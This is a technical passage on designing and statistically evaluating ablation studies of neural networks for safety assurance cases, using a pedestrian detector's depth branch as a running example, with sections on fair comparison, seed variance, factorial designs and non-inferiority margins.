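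Designers can also look for causes inside a trained network. Burton and colleagues trained a network to recognise pedestrians and then covered the lower half of each detected person in the test images. Ten internal signals responded to the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases when it was visible, but in only 5 to 25% when it was covered. This showed that the network had learned to respond to particular body parts, which designers could not have learned from counting its errors.

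### Where the result goes in an assurance case

AMLAS, the University of York's method, has a place for evidence about architecture. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to satisfy.
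2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements that they can measure. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that a box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
3. **Data management.** They prepare separate data for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Model learning.** They create candidate models, test them and select one.
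5. **Verification.** They test the selected model on data that the development team has not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the model still meets the safety requirements inside the complete system.

Developers can return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable outline of claims that developers fill in with their own evidence.

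In the model-learning stage, the top claim is that the development of the model was sufficient. Developers support it by arguing that the selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data and that the development approach was sound. They support the second argument with claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process. Architecture decisions fall under the process claim, and the evidence for them is the model development log, where developers must justify all key decisions and explain how they affect the model's performance or robustness.

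The pedestrian detector's count of 40 misses supports the claim that the model meets its requirements. The comparison between 40 and 46 misses supports the process claim, because it gives a reason for one of the decisions in the log.

Developers do not need an ablation for every decision. In their road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because it has worked in similar applications. But precedent is weaker evidence for a new arrangement, and they say developers who combine techniques in a new way must show that the combination does not undermine the expected benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise want the argument for an algorithm to cover both its general type and its particular form, including the types of layers. They suggest journal articles and operating experience as evidence for the general type. Such evidence is unlikely to settle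 whether this detector should have a depth branch, but a retraining ablation might.

How much the result matters also depends on the requirement. If the limit is 45 misses per thousand, the camera-only network is ruled out. If the limit is 50, both networks are valid, and the developers have to choose the one that best meets all their requirements, including cost and computing time. The goal in one example in the AMLAS guidance is to find the simplest model that meets the safety requirements, which would favour the camera-only network. To include the scanner, the developers would then have to explain why six fewer misses justify the extra hardware and a new way for the car to fail.

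Developers should run the ablation on development or internal test data. If they used the verification data to choose between the full and ablated networks, the final test would no longer be independent of the design.

AMLAS leaves the form of a log entry largely to the developers. To support the argument at the start of this section, an entry on the depth branch would need at least the following:

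| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the component | Miss fewer pedestrians at night |
| Prediction, dated before the runs | Fewer misses at night and about as many by day |
| Result that would count against the component | No reduction in misses at night |
| Exact change | Depth branch removed, merging layer resized, whole network retrained |
| Training of each variant | Data version, settings, amount of tuning, number of weights, seeds |
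| Test data | Version, and number of pedestrians in each combination of light and weather |
| Results | Misses in each condition for every run, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Side effects | False alarms, computing time, misses when the scanner fails |
| Decision | Keep or remove the branch, who decided, and which doubts remain |

With the code and the trained weights as well, a reviewer could ask another team to repeat the experiment.

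### Choosing the test before seeing the result

The date of the prediction matters because the retrospective ablations that Hütten and colleagues describe leave room for bias. People who want a module to look useful can choose which parts to remove, what to measure and when to stop. Bloomfield and colleagues give personal bias as one example of a reason to doubt an assurance case.

The usual safeguard against picking a favourable endpoint after the fact is to fix the endpoint in advance. Designers who measure a dozen quantities and then choose one can probably find one that favours the depth branch. If they commit to the miss rate at night beforehand, the log will show any later switch to a more flattering measure. The log must cover every run, since a team could also repeat the experiment until the chosen endpoint came out well.

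Hütten and colleagues' study shows why making predictions is useful. For each component of the object detectors they examined, they stated what they expected before discussing what they found. They underestimated DETR's encoder and were wrong about the self-attention layers in its decoder. Damaging those layers barely changed the quality of the boxes and slightly improved classification. They suggest that other connections already carry enough information to the next layer, but this explanation came after the result and still needs to be tested. The predictions and results also appeared in the same article, so readers have no separate record of which came first. A dated entry in a development log would give reviewers that record.

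An ablation can still be useful long after the design decision, as long as the endpoint is chosen before the result is known. For example, a company that buys a ten-year-old detector can write down an endpoint and a prediction, then run the experiment to learn whether the depth branch helps.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose the retrained camera-only network had also missed 40 pedestrians. The overarching properties would then be relevant because they explicitly cover parts that a product does not need. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, calls the three properties intent (the written description captures what the product should do), correctness (the product does it under foreseeable operating conditions) and innocuity (parts that the description does not require have no unacceptable impact). An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety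 assessment. Holloway's document is not official guidance.

A product that has all three properties should be fit for approval, though Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that three are enough. Innocuity does not require designers to remove every unneeded part, partly because manufacturers often reuse existing items and need only some of their functions.

If ablating the detector's depth branch had no effect, that would suggest the branch is not needed to meet the requirement on missed pedestrians. It might still be needed to meet another requirement. If the detector must keep working when low sun blinds the camera, the branch could be essential even though removing it makes no difference on an ordinary test set. The designers have to check the whole written description, and test the conditions it mentions, before they classify the branch as unneeded.

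Even if the branch is unneeded, the ablation does not show that it is harmless. The trained two-branch network may still rely on depth measurements and could miss hundreds of pedestrians when the scanner fails, even though a network trained without those measurements does equally well. Together, these results would be a strong reason to remove the branch. The designers would then have to install the retrained camera-only network and test it as a new product, rather than simply disconnect the branch in the old one.

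Most of a neural network does not divide as neatly as this. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) applied the overarching properties to two networks that monitor the backup battery of an aircraft's flight recorder. They found it difficult to identify which parts of a network no requirement calls for, so they argued for innocuity indirectly. They first show that the safety assessment has identified every way in which the network's failures could have an unacceptable effect, and then that its requirements deal with all of those failures. If the network also meets its requirements, none of its parts can have an unacceptable effect, even if no one can say what each part does. They call this an ad hoc solution.

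The indirect argument from 2023 makes innocuity depend on correctness. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, report that work on the battery-health network established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data were not representative enough. Under the 2023 argument, that gap in correctness would leave a gap in innocuity as well.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* extends the argument to requirements on equipment that receives the network's output. A network generally can't detect that its answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong, so the design uses three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The approach still depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and the report acknowledges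 that completeness is hard to prove. An ablation can help by revealing that a trained network depends on a sensor nobody had thought essential. Engineers can then add the loss of that sensor to the list.

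## How should a component be removed so that the comparison is fair?

The argument for the depth branch holds only if the designers compared the two networks fairly. A difference in size or tuning could produce a gap of six missed pedestrians per thousand even if the laser scanner contributed nothing.

### Before training starts

The designers first divide their images into three sets, for training, tuning and comparison, and use the same division for every variant. They keep the verification data separate from all three. They should divide the images by journey, because a camera records many nearly identical frames of the same pedestrian. If some of those frames land in the training set and others in the comparison set, a network can score well by memorizing individual pedestrians. Larger networks often memorize more, so the designers might credit the depth branch with better detection when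 it only added capacity to memorize.

The component itself can also leak information about the test tasks. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four add-ons for an AI coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. An early version of one add-on, a cheat sheet compiled from earlier tasks, contained the file names of 13 of the 17 tasks used to compare the add-ons. An ablation could therefore have credited the cheat sheet for hints it would not provide on new tasks. The researchers now scan it for such names automatically.

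Next, the designers list the variants they will train, including the best simple alternative a sceptic would propose. For the pedestrian detector, that might be a single-branch network that receives the depth measurements as an extra colour channel. If they leave this variant out, they may show that depth measurements help and wrongly conclude that a separate branch helps too.

The designers can delete the depth branch and shrink the merging layer to fit. The merging layer needs a substitute, such as a plain average of the two streams, because a deletion that breaks the network would make any merging layer look indispensable. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, considers such a swap the most rigorous kind of ablation when a component has a natural simpler counterpart. If the average works just as well, the network needs some way of merging its streams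 but doesn't need this particular layer.

### Matching capacity

Suppose the full detector has 10 million weights and 2 million of them belong to the depth branch. The camera-only network then has 8 million, and it may do worse simply because it is smaller. To match the capacity of the two networks, the designers can widen the camera branch. Where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so layers of 100 units would need

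100 × √(10/8) ≈ 112 units.

Suppose the widened camera-only network misses 43 pedestrians, where the narrow one missed 46. Then half of the laser scanner's apparent benefit of six detections came from the full network's larger size. Designers who tested only the narrow network would credit the scanner with three detections that a larger camera branch could have provided.

The narrow network is still worth reporting, because it shows what happens if the team leaves the branch out. The widened one shows whether the weights are more useful for depth or for the camera. Matching the number of weights does not always match the amount of computation, since image networks often reuse weights at every position in the picture. If the car's computer is limited by time rather than memory, the designers should match computation.

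### Tuning every variant

A team has usually spent months tuning the training settings for the full network before it runs an ablation. If it reuses those settings for the camera-only network, it compares a tuned design with an untuned one. Suppose the widened camera-only network misses only 41 pedestrians after the team tunes its learning rate separately. The depth branch's advantage then shrinks from six pedestrians to one, which might be no more than the difference between two random seeds.

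In a fair procedure, researchers give every variant the same number of attempts over the same range of settings and pick the attempt that performs best on the tuning set. This takes a lot of computation, since an original network and six variants with 20 attempts each need 140 training runs before the comparison begins.

Tuning can erase an architectural gain. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom gave several language-model architectures the same extensive automatic tuning. The LSTM, a design from 1997, outperformed newer architectures that were supposed to have surpassed it.

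Researchers still compare new networks against baselines that have barely been tuned. The Well is a large collection of physics simulations used to train networks to predict, for example, how a fluid will move next. Its creators published scores for four networks as illustrations, with little or no tuning and at most 12 hours of training per run, but other researchers used the scores as benchmarks. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tried a few dozen configurations per dataset for one of the four, a Fourier neural operator, under the same time limit. On 15 of 17 tasks, the tuned network had a lower error than those published for the original version and its closest relative. On a task about fluids of different density mixing, tuning brought the error down to 0.13, while all four published errors were above 10, on a scale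 where always guessing the average scores 1.

If someone had added a new layer to that network and beaten the published score, they would have had no evidence that the layer helped. Similarly, the tuned network beat all four published scores on more than half of the tasks, but Pincha and colleagues decline to call it the better architecture because nobody had tuned the two convolutional networks among those it was compared with.

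Tuning doesn't explain every gain, however. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that an AI agent free to change anything about scientific models improved them far more than when it could only tune settings, though half of the 20 starting models were already tuned, which left less room for improvement by tuning. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analysed thousands of experiments run by AI agents and attributed 94% of the variation in average precision to architecture and 6% to settings. But "architecture" included the choice of backbone, the large network that first processes the input. Among experiments with one backbone, the choice of the part that follows it explained only 3.5% of the variation. In *Auto-FL-Research* (2026), tuning a fixed network for recognising handwritten characters raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, and allowing changes to the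 architecture as well raised it by 4.6.

Replacing an entire backbone can therefore affect results far more than any change in learning rate. A depth branch that makes a difference of six pedestrians in a thousand has a much smaller effect, which uneven tuning could easily explain.

### Training and testing

The designers then train every variant with the same seeds and stopping rule. They can give each network the same number of training steps or the same number of hours, but the comparisons differ because a slower network completes fewer steps in an hour. In the physics experiments, 12 hours allowed 596 passes through one dataset and only 4 through another. Seven of the 17 runs were still improving at the time limit, and on one example task, tripling the time cut the error by a further factor of 4.7. A team that sets a short limit may reject a design that learns slowly but would have ended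 up better.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) controlled both size and time in an ablation of a network that learns barrier certificates, which prove that a system is safe. A barrier certificate is a function that gives a number to every state of the system. For a motorway, a state could be the density of traffic along each stretch. The number is low for every starting state and high for every unsafe one. If the system can never move from a state with a low number to one with a high number, it can never become unsafe.

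The systems in the study are monotone, meaning that starting with denser traffic never leads to thinner traffic later. The researchers proved that if such a system is safe, where "unsafe" means that some quantity is too high, then a certificate exists that never falls when the state rises. They designed the Max-Monotone Network to produce only functions of this kind.

Alavi and colleagues compared the Max-Monotone Network with two older monotone architectures, one with the same number of weights and one within 7%. All three had the same data, the same optimizer (the rule for updating weights) and a 12-hour limit. The researchers obtained a certificate with the Max-Monotone Network in 62 seconds for a population model with 2,000 variables and in 542 seconds for a traffic model with 1,000 variables, but obtained none with the older architectures. The limit was roughly 700 times as long as the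 new network needed for the population model and 80 times as long as it needed for the traffic model, so a slightly longer limit would probably not have changed the outcome, though a different optimizer might have. Alavi and colleagues conclude that their network is effective for learning certificates, but they say the result does not imply that the alternatives are unable to represent one.

Designers should score each variant of a pedestrian detector on images that nobody used for tuning. If they try 50 settings for the full network on one set of images and report the best score on those images, part of that score is luck. Krishnamachari warns that such scores measure tuning rather than how well a method generalises. If the camera-only network got only five attempts, it had fewer chances to get a lucky score, and the team would credit the removed branch with a gain that came from extra tuning.

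### Changing one component at a time

With six components and ten seeds, leave-one-component-out requires 70 trainings: ten for the original network and ten for each of the six reduced ones. The procedure is easy to automate, and *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (2019) describes a tool that retrains a chosen network without each of its layers in turn. The designers can instead start from a minimal network and add the components one after another, which also takes 70 trainings.

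In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) changed one setting at a time in an ablation of small networks that help prove properties of computer hardware, such as that a display controller will keep switching the display on. The network gives a number to each state of the hardware. This number must never rise, and it must drop every time the hardware passes through certain states that could recur forever only if the property were false. Because the number can't keep dropping forever, those states can't recur forever, so the property must hold. A separate program checks that the network obeys these rules in every state.

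The default network rescales each input with its own weight, then passes the results through hidden layers of 8 and 5 units. It has a separate set of weights for each state of a small automaton that tracks the property. The researchers tried three other sizes, a fully connected layer in place of the rescaling, and a single network for all the automaton's states. Combining these choices in every way would make 16 networks. A single round of the main experiment, with five tools and 194 tasks, had already taken 104 days of computing, so they trained only the default and five variants, each differing from it in one way.

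| Network | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Default, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units | 93% |
| Hidden layers of 3 and 2 units | 25% |
| Hidden layers of 5 and 3 units | 63% |
| Hidden layers of 15 and 8 units | 74% |
| Fully connected layer in place of rescaling | 24% |
| One network for all automaton states | 39% |

The default is clearly the best of the six overall, but it completed none of the ten display-controller tasks, while the single network for all states completed nine. A larger version of that network might have done well on the other tasks too, but it is one of the ten combinations the researchers didn't train. They also didn't match capacity. With n inputs, rescaling uses n weights and a fully connected layer uses n², so the drop to 24% may be partly due to size.

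### Two branches that do the same job

Suppose a detector has a basic path that always stays in place and two optional branches, A and B. The designers retrain all four versions and measure their accuracy:

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| **With A** | 95 | 94 |
| **Without A** | 94 | 70 |

Removing either branch A or branch B alone lowers the score by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 25. Adding the results of the two single removals would put the branches' combined contribution at only 2 points.

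The interaction measures how far the joint effect of two components departs from the sum of their separate effects. If M₁₁ is the accuracy with both branches, M₁₀ and M₀₁ the accuracy with one, and M₀₀ the accuracy with neither, then

interaction = M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀ = 95 − 94 − 94 + 70 = −23.

Each branch alone raises accuracy from 70% by 24 points, so two independent contributions would add 48, but together the branches add only 25. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Comparing proportional reductions in error avoids that limit, and the branches still overlap. Either one alone cuts the error from 30% to 6%, a fifth of its original size. If adding the other cut it by the same proportion, the error would fall to 1.2%, but it falls only to 5%.

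Adding the branches one after another is misleading in a different way. Whichever branch is added first appears to contribute 24 points and the other 1, so the order determines which one looks important.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, averages a component's contribution over every possible order. Here there are only two orders, and A contributes 24 points when it comes first and 1 when it comes second:

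Shapley value of A = (24 + 1) / 2 = 12.5.

B also gets 12.5, and the two credits add up to the full 25. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes researchers who estimated Shapley values for single units of trained networks to account for such interactions.

Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they don't predict the result of any particular change. Removing B makes the detector 1 point worse and removing both branches makes it 25 points worse, but no version is 12.5 points worse.

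Safety engineers often build in this overlap on purpose so that the system can survive a failure. An ablation on ordinary test data, in which every sensor works, then makes each branch look almost useless, and a manager trying to cut costs may ask why the car has both. If B's purpose is to cover for A, the endpoint should be accuracy when A's sensor has failed. The 94 in the table does not measure this, because it comes from retraining. The designers need to ablate A in the installed network with the weights fixed. Overlap can also show up in fixed-weight tests. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), disabling two layers of a small language model separately lowered a score by 0.374 and 0.517, but disabling both lowered it by 1.107.

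### Testing all combinations, or some of them

Training every combination of components is called a full factorial design. It reveals every interaction among the chosen components, but six components require 2⁶ = 64 networks, or 640 trainings with ten seeds. Giving each network 20 tuning attempts adds 1,280 trainings.

Researchers do run full factorials when there are few components. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on a recommendation system, trained all eight combinations of three components with equal training budgets and calculated interactions with the formula above. It then added a fourth component only to the best combination and the most informative controls, which avoided doubling the number of networks.

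In a fractional factorial design, researchers run only a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues used one for their four add-ons: the cheat sheet, a search tool, a file checker that the agent can call while it works, and an automatic check that stops it from finishing with an invalid file. They tested the 8 of 16 combinations that have an even number of add-ons. Each add-on is present in four of these and absent from the other four, and every other add-on appears in half of each group. This balance lets researchers estimate the average effect of one add-on without the others distorting it.

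The four combinations that included the search tool scored 0.885, 0.857, 0.893 and 0.885, on a scale where 1 means that the agent's file matches the correct one. The four without it scored 0.910, 0.919, 0.921 and 0.917. Search lowered the average score by 0.037, from 0.917 to 0.880, while no other add-on changed it by more than about 0.01.

Testing only these eight combinations makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Search and the final check are both present or both absent exactly when the cheat sheet and the file checker are also both present or both absent, so if one of these pairs interacts, the researchers can't tell which. A fraction may also leave out the design that a team most wants to use. Ho and colleagues expected the best results from the three add-ons other than search. Because that combination has an odd number of add-ons, it wasn't among the eight, and they had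 to test it separately. It scored 0.911, about the same as the agent with no add-ons.

Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs*, a reference table from a statistics software company, lists fractions of 8, 16 and 32 combinations for six components. With ten seeds, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Networks | Trainings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 7 | 70 | Misses redundancy |
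| Add one at a time | 7 | 70 | Credit depends on the order |
| Fraction of 8 | 8 | 80 | Confuses single effects with interactions between pairs |
| Fraction of 16 | 16 | 160 | Can't always tell which pair interacts |
| Fraction of 32 | 32 | 320 | Can't tell some three-way interactions apart |
| Full factorial | 64 | 640 | Cost |

The 16-network fraction is a reasonable compromise for a team that doesn't know where to expect redundancy. Half of its networks lack B, so the estimate of A's effect includes what A contributes when B is missing, and neither branch looks useless. But most of the 16 networks lack several components and are unlike anything the team would install. A team that designed two particular branches to back each other up can do better by removing components one at a time and adding one network without either branch. This takes only 80 trainings and tests the interaction the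 team cares about.

With any of these designs, the result for a component may not hold after the rest of the model changes. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a crystal-structure model with five optional components. Its developers avoided training all 32 combinations by adding the components in sequence and then removing them. Several components that had helped earlier prototypes no longer did, and one consistently made training worse. If designers add a new camera branch to the pedestrian detector, they should therefore repeat the ablation of the depth branch before citing the old result in the assurance case.

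## When is a measured difference large and certain enough to count?

Even a fair comparison can give a different answer when someone repeats it. A new seed will change the gap between the pedestrian detector's two miss rates and may reverse its sign, so the designers need to know how much the gap usually varies.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with only the seed changed. It compares this to calibrating a ruler by measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. The variation between trainings was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted, which allows only for the limited number of test questions.

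### Why two trainings of the same architecture differ

The random seed sets the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and any random changes to those examples, such as cropping. Small early differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. The result also depends on which images ended up in the training and test sets, and on which settings the designers happened to find when tuning.

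Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Drawing a different sample of data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and changing the data order had about the same effect. Repeating the tuning 20 times with each of three search methods caused, on average, as much variation as changing the initial weights.

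These sources overlap. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained 25 image generators from one recipe and scored them with FID, which measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones. The scores averaged 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Training an image generator also involves adding random noise at every step. Varying only that noise gave a standard deviation of 0.34, varying only the initial weights gave 0.29, and varying only the data order gave 0.22. If the sources acted independently, their variances would add up to a standard deviation of

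√(0.34² + 0.29² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.50,

which is more than the 0.44 observed. Fixing one source therefore steadies the results less than its separate measurement suggests. Larger networks and longer training barely reduced the relative spread.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the initial weights or only the data order of a language model produced about 90% of the standard deviation from changing both. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.012 from dividing the data differently and 0.005 from reordering it, although the first figure comes from only three divisions.

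Many designers start from a network that someone else has pretrained on general data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven pretrained networks were each trained further with 14 random seeds. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. A team that starts from a single pretrained network cannot measure the variation between pretraining seeds, even if it runs ten seeds in its own training.

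The amount of variation also depends on what the designers measure. Three trainings of the driving planner in *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points on a standard driving score. For the planners in *VLG-Drive* (2026), the standard deviation between trainings was at most 0.16 points on a standard test but up to 1.06 on a harder one. *PRISM* (2026) compared planners mainly by position error because collision rates varied so much between runs, although collisions matter more to a safety engineer.

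The most extreme case concerns certified robustness, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit recognisers that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. Their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

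### Comparing trainings in pairs

Designers can cancel some of this variation by training both architectures with the same seed and data split, then subtracting one score from the other. If an unlucky split lowers both scores, the difference hardly changes. Different architectures can't start from identical weights, but Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing the runs anyway because it does no harm.

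For n pairs with differences d₁ to dₙ, the mean difference d̄ and the standard deviation s are

d̄ = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n and s = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/(n − 1)),

and the 95% confidence interval for the true average difference is

d̄ ± t × s/√n.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It falls from 4.30 for three pairs to 2.78 for five and 2.05 for thirty, because a standard deviation estimated from more pairs is more reliable.

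Suppose the designers train the detector with and without its depth branch, using five seeds. They subtract the full network's miss rate from the camera-only network's, so a positive number favours the branch. The differences are +1.2, −0.3, +0.9, +0.1 and +0.6 percentage points. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.604, so the interval is

0.5 ± 2.78 × 0.604/√5 = 0.5 ± 0.75,

or about −0.25 to 1.25. The branch won in four of five pairs, and on average it saved five pedestrians per thousand. But the interval includes zero, so the designers haven't established a benefit.

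A similar experiment in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) was more conclusive. It compared two robot-control models over five seeds and found differences of +0.8, +1.7, +1.3, +1.2 and +0.5 points. The mean is 1.1, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.7. Five seeds are enough to keep the interval above zero here because the mean is about twice as large as in the detector example and the differences are more consistent.

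A difference measured over three seeds is rarely certain enough to count. In simulated driving, the planner in *MOVER* (2026) beat a version with a simpler routing component in all three pairs of runs. If the two were equally good, all three pairs would favor the same version a quarter of the time, since 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. *MOVER* describes the gain as consistent in sign but not statistically resolved.

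The n in these formulas is the number of trained pairs. Testing five pairs on 1,000 pedestrians gives an n of 5, not 5,000, because a network's answers all depend on the same training run and so aren't independent. Krishnamachari calls using the larger number pseudoreplication and warns that it can make an interval more than ten times too narrow.

Designers should also control the training seed separately from the test split. *DriveDNA* (2026), a study of driving styles, originally used one seed for both. One model's apparent gain was 1.16 on the study's scale with one seed and 0.05 with another. When the researchers fixed the test split and reran the same training seeds, the gain was 0.07 with both, so most of the original 1.16 had come from the choice of test drives.

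### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The interval from −0.25 to 1.25 is consistent with a loss of 12 pedestrians per thousand, so finding "no significant difference" between the networks does not by itself justify removing the depth branch.

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image classifier and found an average difference of only 0.03 percentage points over three seeds, with an interval from −1.79 to +1.72. It correctly concludes that this doesn't establish equal performance. If the absence of a significant difference were enough to justify removing a component, weaker experiments would make removal easier, because a team that wanted to remove it could train just two pairs of models, get a very wide interval and declare the component useless.

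To justify removal, designers need a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss they will tolerate, fixed before they see the results. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval for the component's benefit, then:

- the component helps if L > 0 (superiority of the full network);
- removal is tolerable if U < m (non-inferiority of the reduced network);
- removal costs too much if L > m;
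- the experiment is inconclusive on both benefit and removal if L ≤ 0 and U ≥ m.

With a margin of 0.5 points, different intervals would lead to these conclusions:

| Interval for the benefit | Does the component help? | Is removal tolerable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | No |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | Yes | Undecided |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.2 to 0.3 | Not established | Yes |
| −0.25 to 1.25 | Not established | Undecided |

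A component can help and still be dispensable, as in the third row, if its benefit is too small to matter.

Drug regulators have long used this method. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends stating the margin in the trial's protocol and justifying it on clinical and statistical grounds. It gives no single rule for the margin's size. In the US, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers using such trials as evidence that a drug works.

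In machine learning, researchers sometimes base the margin on the smallest difference their test can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 percentage points of accuracy because its 2,000 test items can't resolve less, but adds that anyone for whom errors have serious consequences should choose a smaller margin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) justifies its margin partly by how much results vary between seeds. Neither basis is suitable for a pedestrian detector, whose margin should come from the safety requirement. If that requirement allows only two more misses per thousand, the margin is 0.2 points, and the designers need a larger test if theirs can't resolve a difference that small.

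Tolerable losses can also accumulate. Three removals that each lower the score by 0.4 points would individually fall within a margin of 0.5, but together they could lower it by 1.2. Designers can prevent this by comparing every reduced network with the original instead of with the last version that passed.

### How many seeds would settle it

Krishnamachari gives an approximate formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a true difference Δ:

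n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) × s/Δ)²

The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, for a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ = 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these values, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 8 × (s/Δ)². With s = 0.604 and Δ = 0.5, the detector's designers need about 12 pairs. They need about 47 to detect a benefit of 0.25 points, because halving the difference quadruples the number of pairs.

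For non-inferiority, Δ is the margin minus the true loss. If removing the branch causes no loss and the margin is 0.5 points, 12 pairs are enough. If removal causes a loss of 0.3 points, Δ is only 0.2, and the designers need about 73 pairs to show that the loss is within the margin.

These numbers depend on s, and five pairs are too few to estimate it well. The true standard deviation in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.74, so the required number of pairs could be anywhere from 5 to 97. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. The designers should use the pilot only for planning and then fix the final number of pairs, because adding seeds until the interval excludes zero raises the risk of a false positive.

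Bouthillier and colleagues instead judge a difference by how often one architecture beats the other when both are retrained. They suggest that winning at least 75% of the time is a meaningful improvement, and calculate that 29 pairs of training runs are needed to detect it reliably.

More seeds are of limited use if every run shares the same tuning and division of data. If the results of such runs have a correlation ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is

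σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

for k runs. As k grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand runs are worth only two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found nearly this result when they varied only the initial weights. Even on the most favourable task, up to 100 runs were worth about two complete repetitions with fresh data and tuning. Varying everything except the tuning was much better, and for 100 runs it took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

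### Who has to prove what

Designers may have to decide whether to keep the depth branch before they can run 12 pairs, let alone 73. An interval from −0.25 to 1.25 doesn't establish that the branch helps or that removing it is harmless, so the decision depends on which of these the team must show. If added components require evidence of a benefit, the team removes the branch, but if removal requires evidence that it is harmless, the team keeps it.

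*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should keep a component only if it is shown to help, although it also sets margins for how much performance a simpler network may lose. Every component adds work for the people who build and check the system, and the depth branch also depends on a scanner that can fail. If designers needed proof only to remove parts, networks would tend to grow.

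There is a good case for keeping a safety feature unless the evidence shows it is useless, because removing a useful one could kill someone, whereas keeping a useless one wastes money. A safety feature may also help mostly in situations that hardly appear in the test set, so designers should expect an inconclusive result even if the feature is valuable.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a precedent from medicine. The CAP-IT trial tested whether children with pneumonia could take a lower dose of amoxicillin or take it for fewer days. The researchers had to show that the reduced treatment was less than 8 percentage points worse. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The reduced treatment passed because the whole interval was below 8 points.

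But doctors already had good reason to believe that amoxicillin worked. There is no such evidence for an untested depth branch, and calling it a safety feature doesn't provide any. If the label were enough, designers could use it to protect any component from removal.

It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. If the assurance case cites the depth branch as the reason the detector works at night, the designers should have to show that the branch helps at night. Once they have, anyone who wants to remove it should have to show that the detector is non-inferior at night without it. Until the designers have that evidence, they can keep the branch as a precaution, but they can't claim credit for it in the assurance case and must still address the hazards it introduces.

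### Many comparisons and one test set

Suppose the designers test six components in four combinations of light and weather. If none of the components does anything and the 24 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false benefit at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It is simple but strict. With 24 tests, it would widen the interval for the depth branch from 0.5 ± 0.75 to about 0.5 ± 1.9. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those the designers report, which may suit early exploration better than a safety claim.

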